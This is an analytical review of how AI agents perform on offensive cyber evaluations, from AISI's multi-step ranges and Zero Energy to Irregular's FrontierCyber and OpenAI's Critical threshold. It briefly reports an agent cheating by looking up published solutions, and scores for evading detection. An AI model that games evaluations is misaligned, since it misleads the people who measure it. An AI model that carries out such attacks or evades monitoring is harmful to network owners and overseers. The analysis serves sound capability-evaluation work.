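Claude Code has no search program, but it is still a scaffold that keeps a to-do list and can run commands in parallel. When Wang and colleagues put Claude Sonnet 4.5 into a different general agent, it failed to identify an exploitable weakness on any target. The same happened when they kept Claude Code and replaced the model with OpenAI's smaller o4-mini. Claude Code's success therefore depended on both a strong model and a suitable scaffold.

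CheckMate and MazeRunner, by contrast, both beat Claude Code when all three used the same model. There is good evidence that search programs lower cost and give steadier results, at least on short attacks. There is weaker evidence that they let an agent reach targets it couldn't otherwise reach. For CheckMate, that evidence comes from single applications that offer few routes to search among. In the *MazeRunner* tests with Claude Sonnet 4.5, every system fully compromised its Vulhub targets except one that paused for human instructions, and the models often recognised the targets and recalled known solutions. Hiding the names, as Wang and colleagues did, reduces this problem but may not remove it.

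MazeRunner's ten machines are a better test, since they are newer and offer more false trails. Its search program completed 20 more subtasks than Claude Code when both used Claude Sonnet 4.5, but only ten more when both used DeepSeek-V3.2, which suggests that the program does not mainly make up for a weak model. DeepSeek-V3.2's unsuccessful runs also contained execution failures twice as often as Claude Sonnet 4.5's, and choosing a better route doesn't help an agent that can't carry out the attack. A search program may therefore be most useful to models of middling ability, which can execute most steps but lose track of their options.

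Neither paper reports success rates for the strongest models, so it is unclear whether they have passed that point. The missing experiment would test one such model in three versions, all with the same tools, ready-made actions and token limit. The first would have no record of its options, the second would have a record it could consult freely, and the third would have a program that restricts its choices, as CheckMate does. If the second version did as well as the third, the model would need the record but not the program.

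## Long chains of dependent steps in simulated networks

Most of the targets in those comparisons were single applications or machines. Attacking a whole network takes a longer chain of steps. The agent has to keep findings from different machines and combine them much later, an ability that tests of separate skills barely measure.

Irregular's *CyScenarioBench* argues that models often do well on individual tasks, such as writing code or analysing a network, but fail when they have to put the tasks in order, follow a branch or repair their own errors. It gives this as the reason for a benchmark of complete attack scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, from February 2026, fits this pattern. Irregular's *Model Evaluation* reports that it had strong results on single tasks but completed no scenario.

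### The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

Much of the evidence on long chains comes from two AISI ranges. In a statement on SpecterOps' *Cyber Ranges for AI* page, AISI credits the American security company with designing and building them.

The Last Ones is a cyber range, or simulated company network, with about 20 machines divided into four subnets. The agent starts with access to the network and must steal data from a protected internal database. To reach it, the agent has to exploit flaws, steal logins, move between machines and work out what an unfamiliar program does. In other ranges, the agent must also break into the network itself. In *AgentCyberRange* (2026), an open set of ranges, agents such as Codex and Claude Code completed some of the tasks that required both breaking in and taking over further machines.

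Cooling Tower has only seven steps. It simulates an attack on an industrial control system, which runs physical equipment, but part of the route goes through ordinary office IT.

Both ranges give credit for partial progress. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* explains that the steps of The Last Ones are checkpoints along a largely sequential path. The number of completed steps therefore shows roughly how far a run got. McFadyen and colleagues describe a coarser scale that groups the 32 steps into nine milestones. Without partial credit, every model before April 2026 would have scored zero.

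The steps differ greatly in how long they would take a human expert. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* reports that the best run at the time completed 22 of the 32 steps (69%), which corresponds to about six of the 14 hours (43%) an expert would need for the whole task. The completed steps would take the expert about 16 minutes each on average, and the remaining ten about 48 minutes each.

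AISI's later posts put the human time at 20 hours instead of 14. Neither the paper's abstract nor the April 2026 post that uses the higher figure gives a reason, and both describe the same 32 steps. Both figures are estimates rather than timings of people who completed the range. The difference is about half a doubling, or roughly two to four months at the rates AISI has measured for cyber tasks, so it matters little for judging the pace of progress.

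An agent may also complete a step by cheating. In July 2026, AISI reported cheating in all of its cyber evaluations. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues, 2026) describes a run on a commercial practice network in which an agent captured 19 of 27 flags. The researchers discarded the run because the agent had looked up published solutions, and they could confirm only 14 of the flags as genuine.

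### From two steps to the whole chain

The table shows results on The Last Ones. A dash means that AISI's post gives no average.

| Model | Token limit | Average steps (of 32) | Complete runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 10 million | 1.7 | none |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 million | 9.8 | none |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100 million | 16 | none |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | 100 million | 22 | 3 of 10 |
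| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version, May 2026 | 100 million | – | 6 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5, May 2026 | 100 million | – | 3 of 10 |
| Kimi K3, July 2026 | 100 million | 17 | 1 of 10 |

The May results come from AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. The rise from three completions to six is weak evidence of improvement by itself, because two equally good versions of Mythos Preview would show a gap at least this large in more than a third of such comparisons.

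Cooling Tower gives clearer evidence of improvement. The most recent models in AISI's first paper completed an average of only 1.2 to 1.4 of the range's seven steps, and no run completed more than three. In April, Mythos Preview got stuck in the office part of the network, so its failure was not evidence of how well it could handle industrial equipment. The newer version completed the range in three of ten attempts.

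CAISI (2026), the US government's counterpart to AISI, reported that four closed models had completed The Last Ones by July. The best two did so in six and seven of ten attempts. The leading American models averaged 28.5 steps. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was well behind, but anyone can download its parameters.

Open-weight models also provide some evidence that completing a long chain takes more than the skills needed for each step. In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, two of these models compared less well with Claude models on The Last Ones than on short security tasks. The Chinese model GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6 on the short tasks but only the older Opus 4.5 on The Last Ones. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5 on the short tasks but fell below the weaker Sonnet 4.5 on The Last Ones.

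AISI treats this comparison as weaker evidence than the short tasks because it has few ranges, and notes that the step counts can't show why a run stalls. GLM-5.2 reached step 7 with slightly fewer tokens than any other model and kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11, where it stalled. It may have lacked the skill for one particular step or been unable to sustain a long plan.

### What 32 steps in a row require

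If an agent had one try at each step, and each step succeeded independently with probability $p$, it would finish a chain of 32 steps with probability $p^{32}$. To finish 30% of its runs, it would need

$$p=0.3^{1/32}\approx 96.3\%$$

and to finish 60% of them,

$$p=0.6^{1/32}\approx 98.4\%$$

On these assumptions, cutting the failure rate per step from 3.7% to 1.6% doubles the completion rate, so an improvement that looks small at each step can turn an agent that usually fails into one that usually succeeds.

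Real runs break both assumptions, so these percentages don't measure how reliable the models are. The steps aren't independent, because an accurate map of the network helps with every later step and a wrong belief about where a login works can spoil several of them. The agent can also usually try again when a step fails.

Retrying failed steps makes an agent much more likely to finish a long chain. An agent that succeeds 70% of the time at each step would finish 32 steps about once in 90,000 runs with one try per step. Three tries raise its chance of success at each step to 97.3%, and it would finish 42% of its runs. With four tries, it would finish 77%. A complete attack therefore doesn't show that the agent nearly always chose correctly, because it could have chosen wrongly about a dozen times and recovered. To recover, the agent must be able to tell when a step has failed, and the failures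 must do no harm.

The results also differ from the simple formula. Mythos Preview finished 30% of its runs in April, for which the formula predicts an average of about 18 steps, but it averaged 22. Its seven failed runs averaged nearly 18 steps, compared with a predicted 12. Opus 4.6 averaged 16 steps, for which the formula predicts about one finished run in five, but it finished none of its ten runs.

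With so few runs, either difference could be due to chance. But we would expect both if agents can get past the easier steps by retrying and a few hard steps late in the chain stop most runs. Judging by AISI's estimate of human time, the late steps also seem to be the hardest. If a few hard steps do stop most runs, the length of the chain matters less than it appears to, and a model's success depends largely on whether it can get through those steps.

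### More tokens

On The Last Ones, each doubling of the token budget adds roughly the same number of steps to an agent's progress. AISI found no plateau up to 100 million tokens. Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59% and required no special skill from the person running the agent.

Budgets matter for shorter tasks as well. For its *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, AISI gave agents up to 50 million tokens per attempt on part of its private task collection, and Irregular allowed up to 1,000 turns on part of its own collection. Both used scaffolds that condensed old context. Agents solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 to 50 million tokens. The average AISI run at the higher limit cost about $10.

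These gains might come from persistence alone, without foresight. If tasks vary in difficulty, repeated tries solve the easy ones early and the hard ones slowly, so a growing budget brings steady progress, but each gain takes more tries than the last.

Blind persistence doesn't fully explain the gains from larger token budgets, however, because an agent must also be able to do something new with the extra tokens. Older models gained much less, even with the same type of scaffold. AISI says many earlier models had plateaued because they lost track of their situation, recovered badly from failures or planned poorly over long stretches.

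Extra tokens also can't easily replace a better model. Opus 4.6 went from 9.8 steps at 10 million tokens to about 16 at 100 million, a gain of slightly less than two steps per doubling. Mythos Preview sometimes finished within 100 million tokens, but Opus 4.6 would need about 38 billion if its rate of gain continued. One such attempt would cost over $30,000 at the roughly $85 that AISI paid for a 100-million-token run. This extrapolation is crude, since a single step that Opus 4.6 couldn't do would stop it at any budget.

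The budget also has to go into one continuous run, because the agent needs to build on what it has already found. No model that AISI tested completed The Last Ones with fewer than 30 million tokens, according to The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents can actually do*. Ten separate attempts of 10 million tokens would therefore all have failed, although together they would have used as many tokens as one full run.

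A benefit from longer runs is evidence that an agent accumulates knowledge, but not necessarily that it plans. An agent that kept a good list of logins and tried each one on every new machine would also benefit. To tell the two apart, testers could stop a run halfway and continue it in two ways, once with the agent's full history and once with a fresh copy of the model that receives only the facts discovered so far. If the fresh copy did just as well, the earlier tokens had helped by uncovering facts rather than by forming a plan. If it did worse, the reasoning or intentions in the history had also helped.

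To measure how well an agent uses its budget, Irregular proposes cost per success, the total cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. It is high at very small budgets because almost nothing succeeds. It falls as the budget grows, then rises again because the extra tokens go to runs in which the agent has already made a fatal error or is following a dead end. An agent that recognised such runs and stopped would avoid much of that rise. AISI and Irregular both measured this rise on difficult tasks, so these agents kept using tokens after their chances of success had become poor.

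It is unclear whether the gains from long runs extend to other work. AISI notes, citing METR's results, that these gains may not hold for all software engineering tasks.

### Time horizons for cyber tasks

A time horizon expresses a model's ability as the length of task it can complete. Testers find out or estimate how long a human expert would need for each task, measure how often the model succeeds, and fit a curve in which success becomes less likely as the tasks get longer. METR developed the method for software tasks, using a curve of the form

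$$P(t)=\frac{1}{1+(t/h)^b}$$

Here $t$ is the time a human takes to do a task, $P(t)$ is the model's chance of success, and $b$ determines how steeply that chance falls as $t$ increases. The model's 50% horizon, $h$, is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. Its 80% horizon is shorter, for example a quarter of $h$ when $b=1$.

AISI uses the 80% horizon. It has timed human experts on more than a third of its short tasks and uses expert estimates for the rest. It limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of 16 minutes, so it would succeed 80% of the time on tasks like AISI's that take a human expert 16 minutes.

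In November 2025, AISI estimated that the horizon was doubling every eight months, or growing nearly threefold a year. By February 2026, AISI put the doubling time since late 2024 at 4.7 months, or nearly sixfold growth a year. Leaving out any one model gives an estimate between 4.1 and 5.0 months. METR's software tasks give a similar doubling time of 4.2 months.

Another safety research firm, Lyptus Research, applied METR's method to cyber tasks with ten professional security experts. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that the time horizon on these tasks has doubled every 9.8 months since 2019, and every 5.7 months since 2024. With two million tokens, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex had 50% horizons of about three hours.

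An earlier study with the same method, *Extending cyber task horizons* (2025), found a doubling time of about five months but a 50% horizon of only six minutes for the best models then available. It gave each model one attempt, and its human times relied heavily on AI assistance. The three studies agree much more closely on how fast the horizon is growing than on its length, which depends on the choice of tasks, the required success rate and the token limit.

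Raising the token limit can greatly increase a model's measured horizon. *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*, a web summary of the Lyptus study, reports that GPT-5.3-Codex's horizon rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours when the researchers reran its failed tasks with 10 million tokens. At a doubling time of 5.7 months, that equals about ten months of progress. But rerunning only the failed tasks also gave the model a second chance at each of them. It would probably have passed some of them under the old limit, so the increase overstates the effect of the extra tokens.

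AISI's tasks are now too easy to measure the newest models precisely. The longest takes an expert 12 hours, and only six take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six every time, even with the 2.5-million-token limit. GPT-5.5 always solved five of them under that limit, and it always solved the sixth once AISI removed it. Locating a model's horizon on the curve requires tasks that the model often fails, and hardly any are left. Both models are clearly above the earlier trend, but any figure for how far above is a guess.

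Without the token limit, models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate their horizons. The published horizons therefore partly measure how efficiently a model uses tokens. AISI keeps the limit so that it can compare models over time, and acknowledges that the resulting horizons understate what the models can do.

Results on the six long tasks also show that a task's structure matters. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt, but its newer version still failed the range The Last Ones four times in ten. The range takes longer, an estimated 20 hours, so length could explain some of the difference. It also spreads the work over many machines, whereas the six tasks are self-contained. AISI doesn't use its ranges to calculate horizons because it has too few of them.

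### Ranges with active defenders

Agents can retry freely on The Last Ones, because there are no defenders and no penalty for setting off an alarm. Suppose again that an agent succeeds at each step 70% of the time, but can now retry without limit. It always finishes the 32 steps, after about 14 failures on average. If each failure has a 5% chance of alerting a defender who ends the attack, the agent finishes only 51% of its runs. At 10%, it finishes 26%. Such a defender would stop an agent that relies on retrying much more often than one that predicts which actions will work.

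The two most direct experiments come from companies that sell related products. Alias Robotics, a Spanish firm, develops AI systems for attack and defence, and CYBER RANGES sells security exercises. In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, their researchers used Claude Opus 4.6 to attack the same networks with and without defending agents. Each session on the two networks in the table lasted an hour.

| Defence | Flags taken on 6 machines (of 6) | Flags taken on 30 machines (of 30) |
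|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 20 |
| One machine defended | 4 | 18 to 21 |
| Every machine defended | 0 | 0 |

Defending one machine helped little, because the attacker found another with the same flaw or never needed the defended one. Defending every machine stopped the attack completely, but on the larger network the defending agents blocked so much traffic that every server became unreachable. One defender locked itself out of its own machine. A company whose web servers stop answering has lost the service it wanted to protect, so the attacker's failure doesn't show that the defenders could have kept a working network safe.

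The paper's summary figures are also more favourable than its table. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues write that the share of captured flags fell from 100% to 0% on both networks, but on the larger one the attacker had taken only 20 of 30 flags without any defence. They credit the defender with a 33% success rate when the attacker took the same 20 flags again. Alias Robotics' press release *Operating cyber defense at AI speed* (2026) repeats the claimed fall from 100% to 0%.

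The tests also included two commercial ranges with more complex networks, where the defenders knew the layout, had the administrators' passwords and had 30 minutes to prepare. On a military network, the defenders cut the number of captured machines from 16 to none. On a company network, they slowed the attacker to about a third of its speed and cut the number of captured machines by 45%. When a smaller model defended the company network instead, the attacker captured 11 of 13 machines, as many as with no defender.

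In *Synthetic APTs*, Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2026) repeated the contest 20 times on the same two ranges, again with Opus 4.6 as the attacker. They count all ten attacks on the company network as successful and none of the ten on the military network, and conclude that network layout alone decided the outcome. The company network let an attacker move fairly freely once inside, while the military network kept its sections strictly separate.

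The defender also seems to have mattered. On the company network, the attacker captured an average of 4.6 machines when Opus 4.6 defended and 9.8 when the smaller model did. In one run, Opus 4.6 had changed all the domain's passwords before the attack began, and the attacker captured only two machines at the edge of the network. The paper still counts this as a success for the attacker, although its rule requires three captured machines or control of the domain. The run resembles the broken-step test because the defender removed something that later steps needed, and the attacker did not find another way to continue.

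The results on the military network, nine successful defences and one draw, are harder to interpret because the attacker had only about five and a half hours. In the earlier study, an unopposed attacker needed about 48 hours, over several sessions, to take over the whole network, compared with four hours for the company network. Most of those sessions without a defender ended with some machines captured, so the defenders may have helped, but strict separation and the short time limit could explain much of the result.

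Neither study compares Opus 4.6, which never completed The Last Ones, with a stronger attacking model, so it is unknown how the models that usually complete that range would do against a defender who reacts. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* calls for tests with active defenders, and AISI has said it will add them. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that AISI's hardest range so far, Zero Energy, has automatic protection on its machines but no security team. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre therefore cautions, in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, that the Zero Energy results are not evidence that a model could evade a capable security team.

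## Finding attack paths that nobody planted

The designers of the range The Last Ones included a complete route to its database, so a route is certain to exist, though following it may take a lot of skill. On a real network, an attacker has to search without knowing whether there is a route at all, because the owners have tried to close every one they could think of.

AISI and OpenAI both describe recent attacks as "novel", a word that covers three kinds of discovery. An agent may find a new route by combining known weaknesses in an order that nobody has written down, find a new flaw in a program using standard security research methods, or, more rarely, invent a new method. A new route is the most direct evidence of planning or search, while a new flaw mainly shows that the agent can work out how a program behaves.

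### How much of a score could be memory

Many security exercises have public solutions. After a capture-the-flag competition, players often publish write-ups of how they took each flag, and these can end up in a model's training text. According to Ghanem, AISI adapted public capture-the-flag tasks before it built its own ranges. A high score on such tasks may therefore show only that the model remembers the answers.

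Two scores for GPT-6 Astra give some idea of how large the effect could be. OpenAI reports that Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says the company was concerned about contamination, meaning test material in the training text. It therefore built a second version from 20 more recently disclosed serious flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs the programs in web pages. Astra scored 39.0% on that version, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*.

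A simple model helps to interpret the gap. Suppose a model remembers a solution to a share $r$ of the tasks and succeeds at a rate $q$ on the rest. Its score is then

$$S=r+(1-r)\,q$$

If the recent flaws are as hard as the old ones, $q$ is 0.39, and $S$ can reach 100% only if $r=1$, meaning that Astra remembered a solution to every old task. This is possible, since all the old flaws were public. But the recent flaws may also be harder to exploit, and the two tests may count success differently. The difference of 61 percentage points therefore probably overestimates the effect of memory.

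In the remaining 39%, Astra could still have remembered how people exploited similar flaws. But memory can't explain everything it did, because during the test it also found two flaws that the software's makers didn't know about and used them in an attack.

A test without a planted path is a stronger answer to the memorisation objection, because nobody can have published the route through a new network if even its builders don't know of one. The model may still remember every method it uses and many of the flaws it encounters. Failures are also harder to interpret, because there may have been no path to find, and a success may depend on a mistake that the builders made without noticing, as happened in AISI's test.

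### Zero Energy

On 1 December 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* reported the first results from a range with no planted path. Zero Energy imitates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI built it with SpecterOps over five months, and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review its security design. Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido* adds, citing another outlet's summary, that this review found no complete route to the goal. If so, the route was unknown even to experts who had looked for one, which is a stronger claim than that nobody had planted it.

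The network has three separately administered parts, for corporate work, management and research. Its protections include a single sign-on system, a dedicated computer for the most powerful administrator accounts, and internal traffic that is signed or encrypted, according to Help Net Security. The agent started on a machine that could reach the network, but it had no login. Its task was to gain administrative control of the research systems, which it proved by retrieving a secret belonging to their main administrator. AISI gave it only this objective, with no internet access.

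AISI tested three OpenAI models with their cyber safeguards disabled. The newest, GPT-6.2 Astra, was unreleased when AISI tested it from 10 to 13 November, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026).

| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
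| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | – | – |

An unrelated infrastructure fault ended a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run used 73.1 million tokens, less than the 100 million AISI allows on The Last Ones. Headlines mostly reported its fastest run, which took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, but a typical run took almost three times as long. Some coverage compared those five hours with the five months spent building the test. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that this compares passing a test with making one, and is not a comparison between human and AI attackers.

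Twelve successes in twelve runs leave some doubt about reliability even on this network. If GPT-6.2 Astra really solved it 78% of the time, it would still have a one in 20 chance of a perfect record, since

$$0.78^{12}\approx 0.05$$

The more important limit is that all 23 successes were on one network. A model that can find a weakness in a network may find it in every run, so the perfect record shows little about how many other networks the model would compromise.

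GPT-5.6 Sol came out only a few months before the other two models, so its training data presumably covered most of the same standard methods. If recalling those methods had been enough, it should have succeeded at least occasionally. However, AISI acknowledges that it might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompting, so its failure doesn't prove that it lacked an ability the others have.

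### Experiments as part of an attack

Both Astra models treated the network as an open research problem. According to AISI's technical report, quoted by Help Net Security, they formed hypotheses, tested them with experiments, combined findings from different systems, and built or repaired their own tools. They drew on knowledge of network protocols, cryptography and operating system internals. *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (The Jakarta Post, 2026) quotes AISI describing this as "original and experimental security research". AISI says it had not seen such behaviour in its ranges before.

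Vulnerability research mostly consists of testing hypotheses. The researcher suspects that a program doesn't behave as its makers intended, works out what would happen if that were true, and tries it. GPT-6 Astra did this in one of Irregular's tests on real products. It found that an app with permission only to read text messages on a modern phone could also alter or delete them. It first reverse-engineered the relevant parts of the phone's software, then confirmed that the idea worked on message databases of its own before using it on the message it had to change.

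Trying the idea on its own data first did not bring the model visibly closer to the target. It made sense only because the model would later need to know whether the method worked, so it fits the definition of planning better than reacting to the latest output does. But testing on a copy is standard practice, and a model could have picked up the habit from its training text. It can't have copied the particular hypothesis if nobody had published the flaw.

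Good experiments also take far fewer attempts than guessing. Suppose a server rejects a request and there are 16 equally plausible explanations. An agent that tries a fix for each explanation in turn may need 15 attempts to find the right one. If each experiment instead rules out half of the remaining explanations, the agent needs four, since $2^4=16$. Few real experiments divide the possibilities so evenly, but the difference helps explain how an agent could get through a network with too many possible routes to try them all.

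It is harder to judge how far the Astra models worked like this on Zero Energy. AISI's description is a qualitative interpretation of what they did, and a median run of 15 hours leaves room for a lot of trial and error between the good ideas. AISI writes only that the models "may possess" greater problem-solving ability than earlier ones. The new behaviour could also partly reflect the new range, because an agent on The Last Ones can reach the goal by finding the weaknesses that the designers left, so it has less reason to do its own research.

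### A setup error and other differences from a real network

A mistake in the range's network settings gave the models access to internal systems at the start, when they should have had to take over the company's outward-facing machines first. They still had no logins, but they began "from a position of assumed compromise", as AISI put it in a statement Mathur quotes in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. The runs are therefore not evidence that the models could have got in from outside.

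The error also complicates the claim that nobody had planted a path. The builders created this opening by accident, and AISI's own review missed it, according to Diario TI. Real administrators make such mistakes too, so a network with an accidental opening is a fair target, but it isn't the network AISI thought it had built. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI had predicted no model released in 2026 would solve Zero Energy. That prediction was about the intended design, so its failure is weaker evidence of unexpectedly fast progress than it appears. The opening didn't make the rest easy, though, since GPT-5.6 Sol presumably had the same advantage and still failed.

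The lack of human defenders makes the results a much weaker guide to what would happen at a real company, where a security team would have most of a day to notice a typical run. There is also little sign that Astra has become better at hiding. In Irregular's short exercises on evading detection, GPT-6 Astra scored 52% and GPT-5.6 Sol 51%, while scores in the other categories rose. The lack of defenders matters less for the narrower question of whether a model can discover a route, although it did let the model run failed experiments without any risk of being caught.

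AISI had also switched off a Windows feature that isolates login secrets from the rest of a machine, because it did not work well on the simulated hardware. Attackers often use stolen logins to move through a network, so this may have removed a real obstacle. Only another test could show whether either model would have got past it.

The machines also lacked the most recent updates, because their software dated from before September 2026. This makes the network less secure than an up-to-date one, but it probably doesn't bring the memorisation objection back. GPT-6 Astra came out at the beginning of September, so its training data is unlikely to cover flaws that became public after that, though the training data of GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, might.

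The network's small size could have helped or hindered the models. It has no cloud services, real users or the old, half-forgotten systems that most companies have. Any of these can give an attacker a way in, but a larger network also has many more dead ends. Infosecurity Magazine reports that Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, said the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones. According to Help Net Security, he thinks it possible, and perhaps likely, that the newest models could break into some British companies' networks by themselves.

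AISI calls its results "a floor, not a ceiling", since a better scaffold, a larger budget or human help might improve them. This is right about the network the models faced, but less clearly so about hardened networks in general, because the setup error, the missing protection and the old updates all made this one easier to attack than it was designed to be.

### A five-step route through AISI's own cloud

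AISI has also run models against a system that it built for use rather than for testing. AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes a two-week exercise on a separate copy of the cloud platform where its researchers work. The copy had the same defences but no real users or data. The assumed attacker already had an ordinary researcher's access and wanted to reach other people's data or take their logins.

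The staff tried several leading models in three ways. A coding agent reviewed the platform's source code, an autonomous agent ran inside the copy, and a security researcher directed a model and approved each action before it ran.

Reviewing the code produced the most reports of serious problems, but many of these turned out to be minor or impossible to exploit. Some described compromises the engineers had made on purpose. For others, the model had not checked another part of the code that already guarded against the weakness. Code review was the easiest method to start, but it became the most laborious because sorting the reports took so much of the most experienced engineers' time.

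The autonomous agent and the researcher working with a model found the same unexpected weakness in how the platform kept its users apart. An ordinary user could link five independent steps to reach other users' work and data without those users doing anything. One model found the attack for less than £150 in tokens, excluding staff time. AISI's engineers could follow the attack once they saw it, but they found it unintuitive and thought a routine review would probably have missed it.

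This was AISI's own private platform, so nobody could have published a solution to it, and its owners would have had good reason to close the route if they had known about it. The case therefore avoids the main doubt about Zero Energy, that a hurried mistake in a test network may be easier to find than one that has survived normal use. It also covers a cloud system, which Zero Energy lacks. In other respects it is the easier test, because the attacker began with a legitimate account and needed only five steps, which an agent could have found one at a time by checking what it could do after each. The engineers' surprise suggests that the route was new to them, but it doesn't show that the model foresaw at the first step where the route would lead.

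The exercise also produced some evidence on detection, which was missing from Zero Energy. A basic commercial alarm system flagged none of the autonomous agent's activity, but a more advanced monitoring system flagged some of it as abnormal, including repeated attempts to take on other identities. So whether a company would notice such an agent depends on which tools it has bought and whether someone reads the alerts.

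### Real products without a known flaw

Irregular's FrontierCyber suite, which also has no planted flaws, tests agents on single software and hardware products instead of a whole network. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of the 226 challenges and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. Irregular groups the challenges by predicted difficulty:

| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
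| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

The predictions match the results only loosely. GPT-5.6 Sol did about equally well on the first three groups, and GPT-6 Astra did better on the hard challenges than on the medium ones. This isn't surprising, because a target's real difficulty depends on flaws that nobody has found yet. When designers plant a route, they can count its steps and estimate how long a person would need for each. Irregular publishes no formula for its predictions, but without a known route, any estimate has to rely on general features of the target, such as how well its makers have protected it.

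Partial progress is hard to measure for the same reason. The Last Ones gives credit for each of its 32 steps, but an open-ended challenge has no list of steps to score. An agent that has learned a lot about a program may be close to breaking it or may have spent hours on a part with no flaw. Irregular's published results count only solved challenges, so a score of zero on the elite group could mean that the models got nowhere, that they nearly succeeded several times, or that some of the targets had no exploitable weakness.

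Successes are much easier to interpret. GPT-6 Astra found a flaw in a widely used database system that would let an attacker who can reach the server run commands on it. The flaw also affected the latest version available at the time. The model found another flaw in the engine that runs web pages' code in a common browser. Irregular is reporting all the new flaws to the software's makers and has left out the technical details. Because these flaws were new, the attacks can't have come from published solutions to them. But not all 86 successes required a discovery, since in some challenges the agent could exploit a known flaw in a realistic installation.

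GPT-6 Astra's advantage over GPT-5.6 Sol may lie in choosing what to investigate. Sol could already do most of Irregular's shorter, well-defined exercises in finding and exploiting flaws, scoring 85% to Astra's 100%. On FrontierCyber, where the models had to decide for themselves what was worth investigating, Sol's success rate was only 15%, compared with 38% for Astra. However, the real products in FrontierCyber may simply have been better protected, which could also explain the gap.

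### What counts as hardened

Irregular concludes that GPT-6 Astra's abilities "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets". Three months later, AISI reported that the same model had solved a hardened network in every completed run, but it used "hardened" in a different sense.

AISI uses "hardening" to describe how people set up and run a whole network. Zero Energy follows many recommended practices, such as restricting the most powerful accounts, but it didn't have every protection turned on. Irregular doesn't define "fully hardened", but its browser test suggests a meaning. The test ran with the browser's sandbox off. A sandbox confines what a web page can do, so that a flaw in one part of the browser doesn't give an attacker the rest of the computer. Irregular points out that, with ordinary settings, the attacker would need another flaw to escape the sandbox. A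 fully hardened target therefore seems to be a product with all its layers of defence in place.

An attacker can take over a well-run network without defeating any such product, because the weakness may lie in how the network's programs, accounts and permissions fit together. The weakness in AISI's cloud platform, for example, came from how AISI had configured it. Both results can be true if GPT-6 Astra is good at finding the weakest combination in a network but could not, in Irregular's tests, break a single product that its makers had protected at every layer.

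OpenAI's own tests are harder to reconcile with Irregular's conclusion. According to *Path to Astra*, the model attacked a "hardened browser and operating system" in expert-led assessments. It escaped the browser's sandbox and ran commands on the computer after the browser opened a prepared file. In the operating system, it combined several flaws to go from an ordinary user's rights to full control.

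OpenAI may have used different products, or protected them less completely than Irregular did. The experts may also have helped by choosing where the model should look. Models struggled with that choice on the university network, where they often needed hints to succeed. Outsiders can't tell which explanation is right without the product names or session records. Irregular's result is somewhat more informative about what Astra can do by itself, because it comes from a fixed set of challenges and includes the failures.

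### OpenAI's Critical threshold

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is the company's own set of rules for deciding how dangerous a model's abilities are and what safeguards they require. For cybersecurity, Critical is the highest level. In August 2026, OpenAI said that it could not rule out this level for Astra, after rating GPT-5.6 Sol and other earlier models as High. On 1 September it decided that Astra had reached it. A model qualifies if it meets either of two conditions:

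- It can find previously unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened, critical real-world systems and turn them into working attacks, without human intervention.
- It can devise and carry out novel end-to-end strategies for attacks on hardened targets when it has only a high-level goal.

The evidence in *Path to Astra* bears mainly on the first condition. It consists of the two ExploitBench scores, the unknown flaws that Astra found along the way, and the attacks on the browser and the operating system. This shows that Astra can find and exploit serious flaws, but the condition requires success in *many* hardened systems, and the post describes two. The condition also requires success without human intervention, whereas OpenAI says Astra can work without a person "guiding each step". A session in which an expert chooses the target and steps in occasionally would fit that description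 without fully meeting the condition. OpenAI based its decision on all its evidence together, and it may have had more than it published.

The second condition is closely related to planning, because to meet it a model has to turn a general goal into a sequence of steps against a particular target, rather than exploit flaws as they come up. *Path to Astra* describes no attack on a whole network, so in September there was little published evidence for this condition. Zero Energy comes closest to testing it directly. AISI says its results support the Critical rating and, according to Thesis9, specifically mentions this condition.

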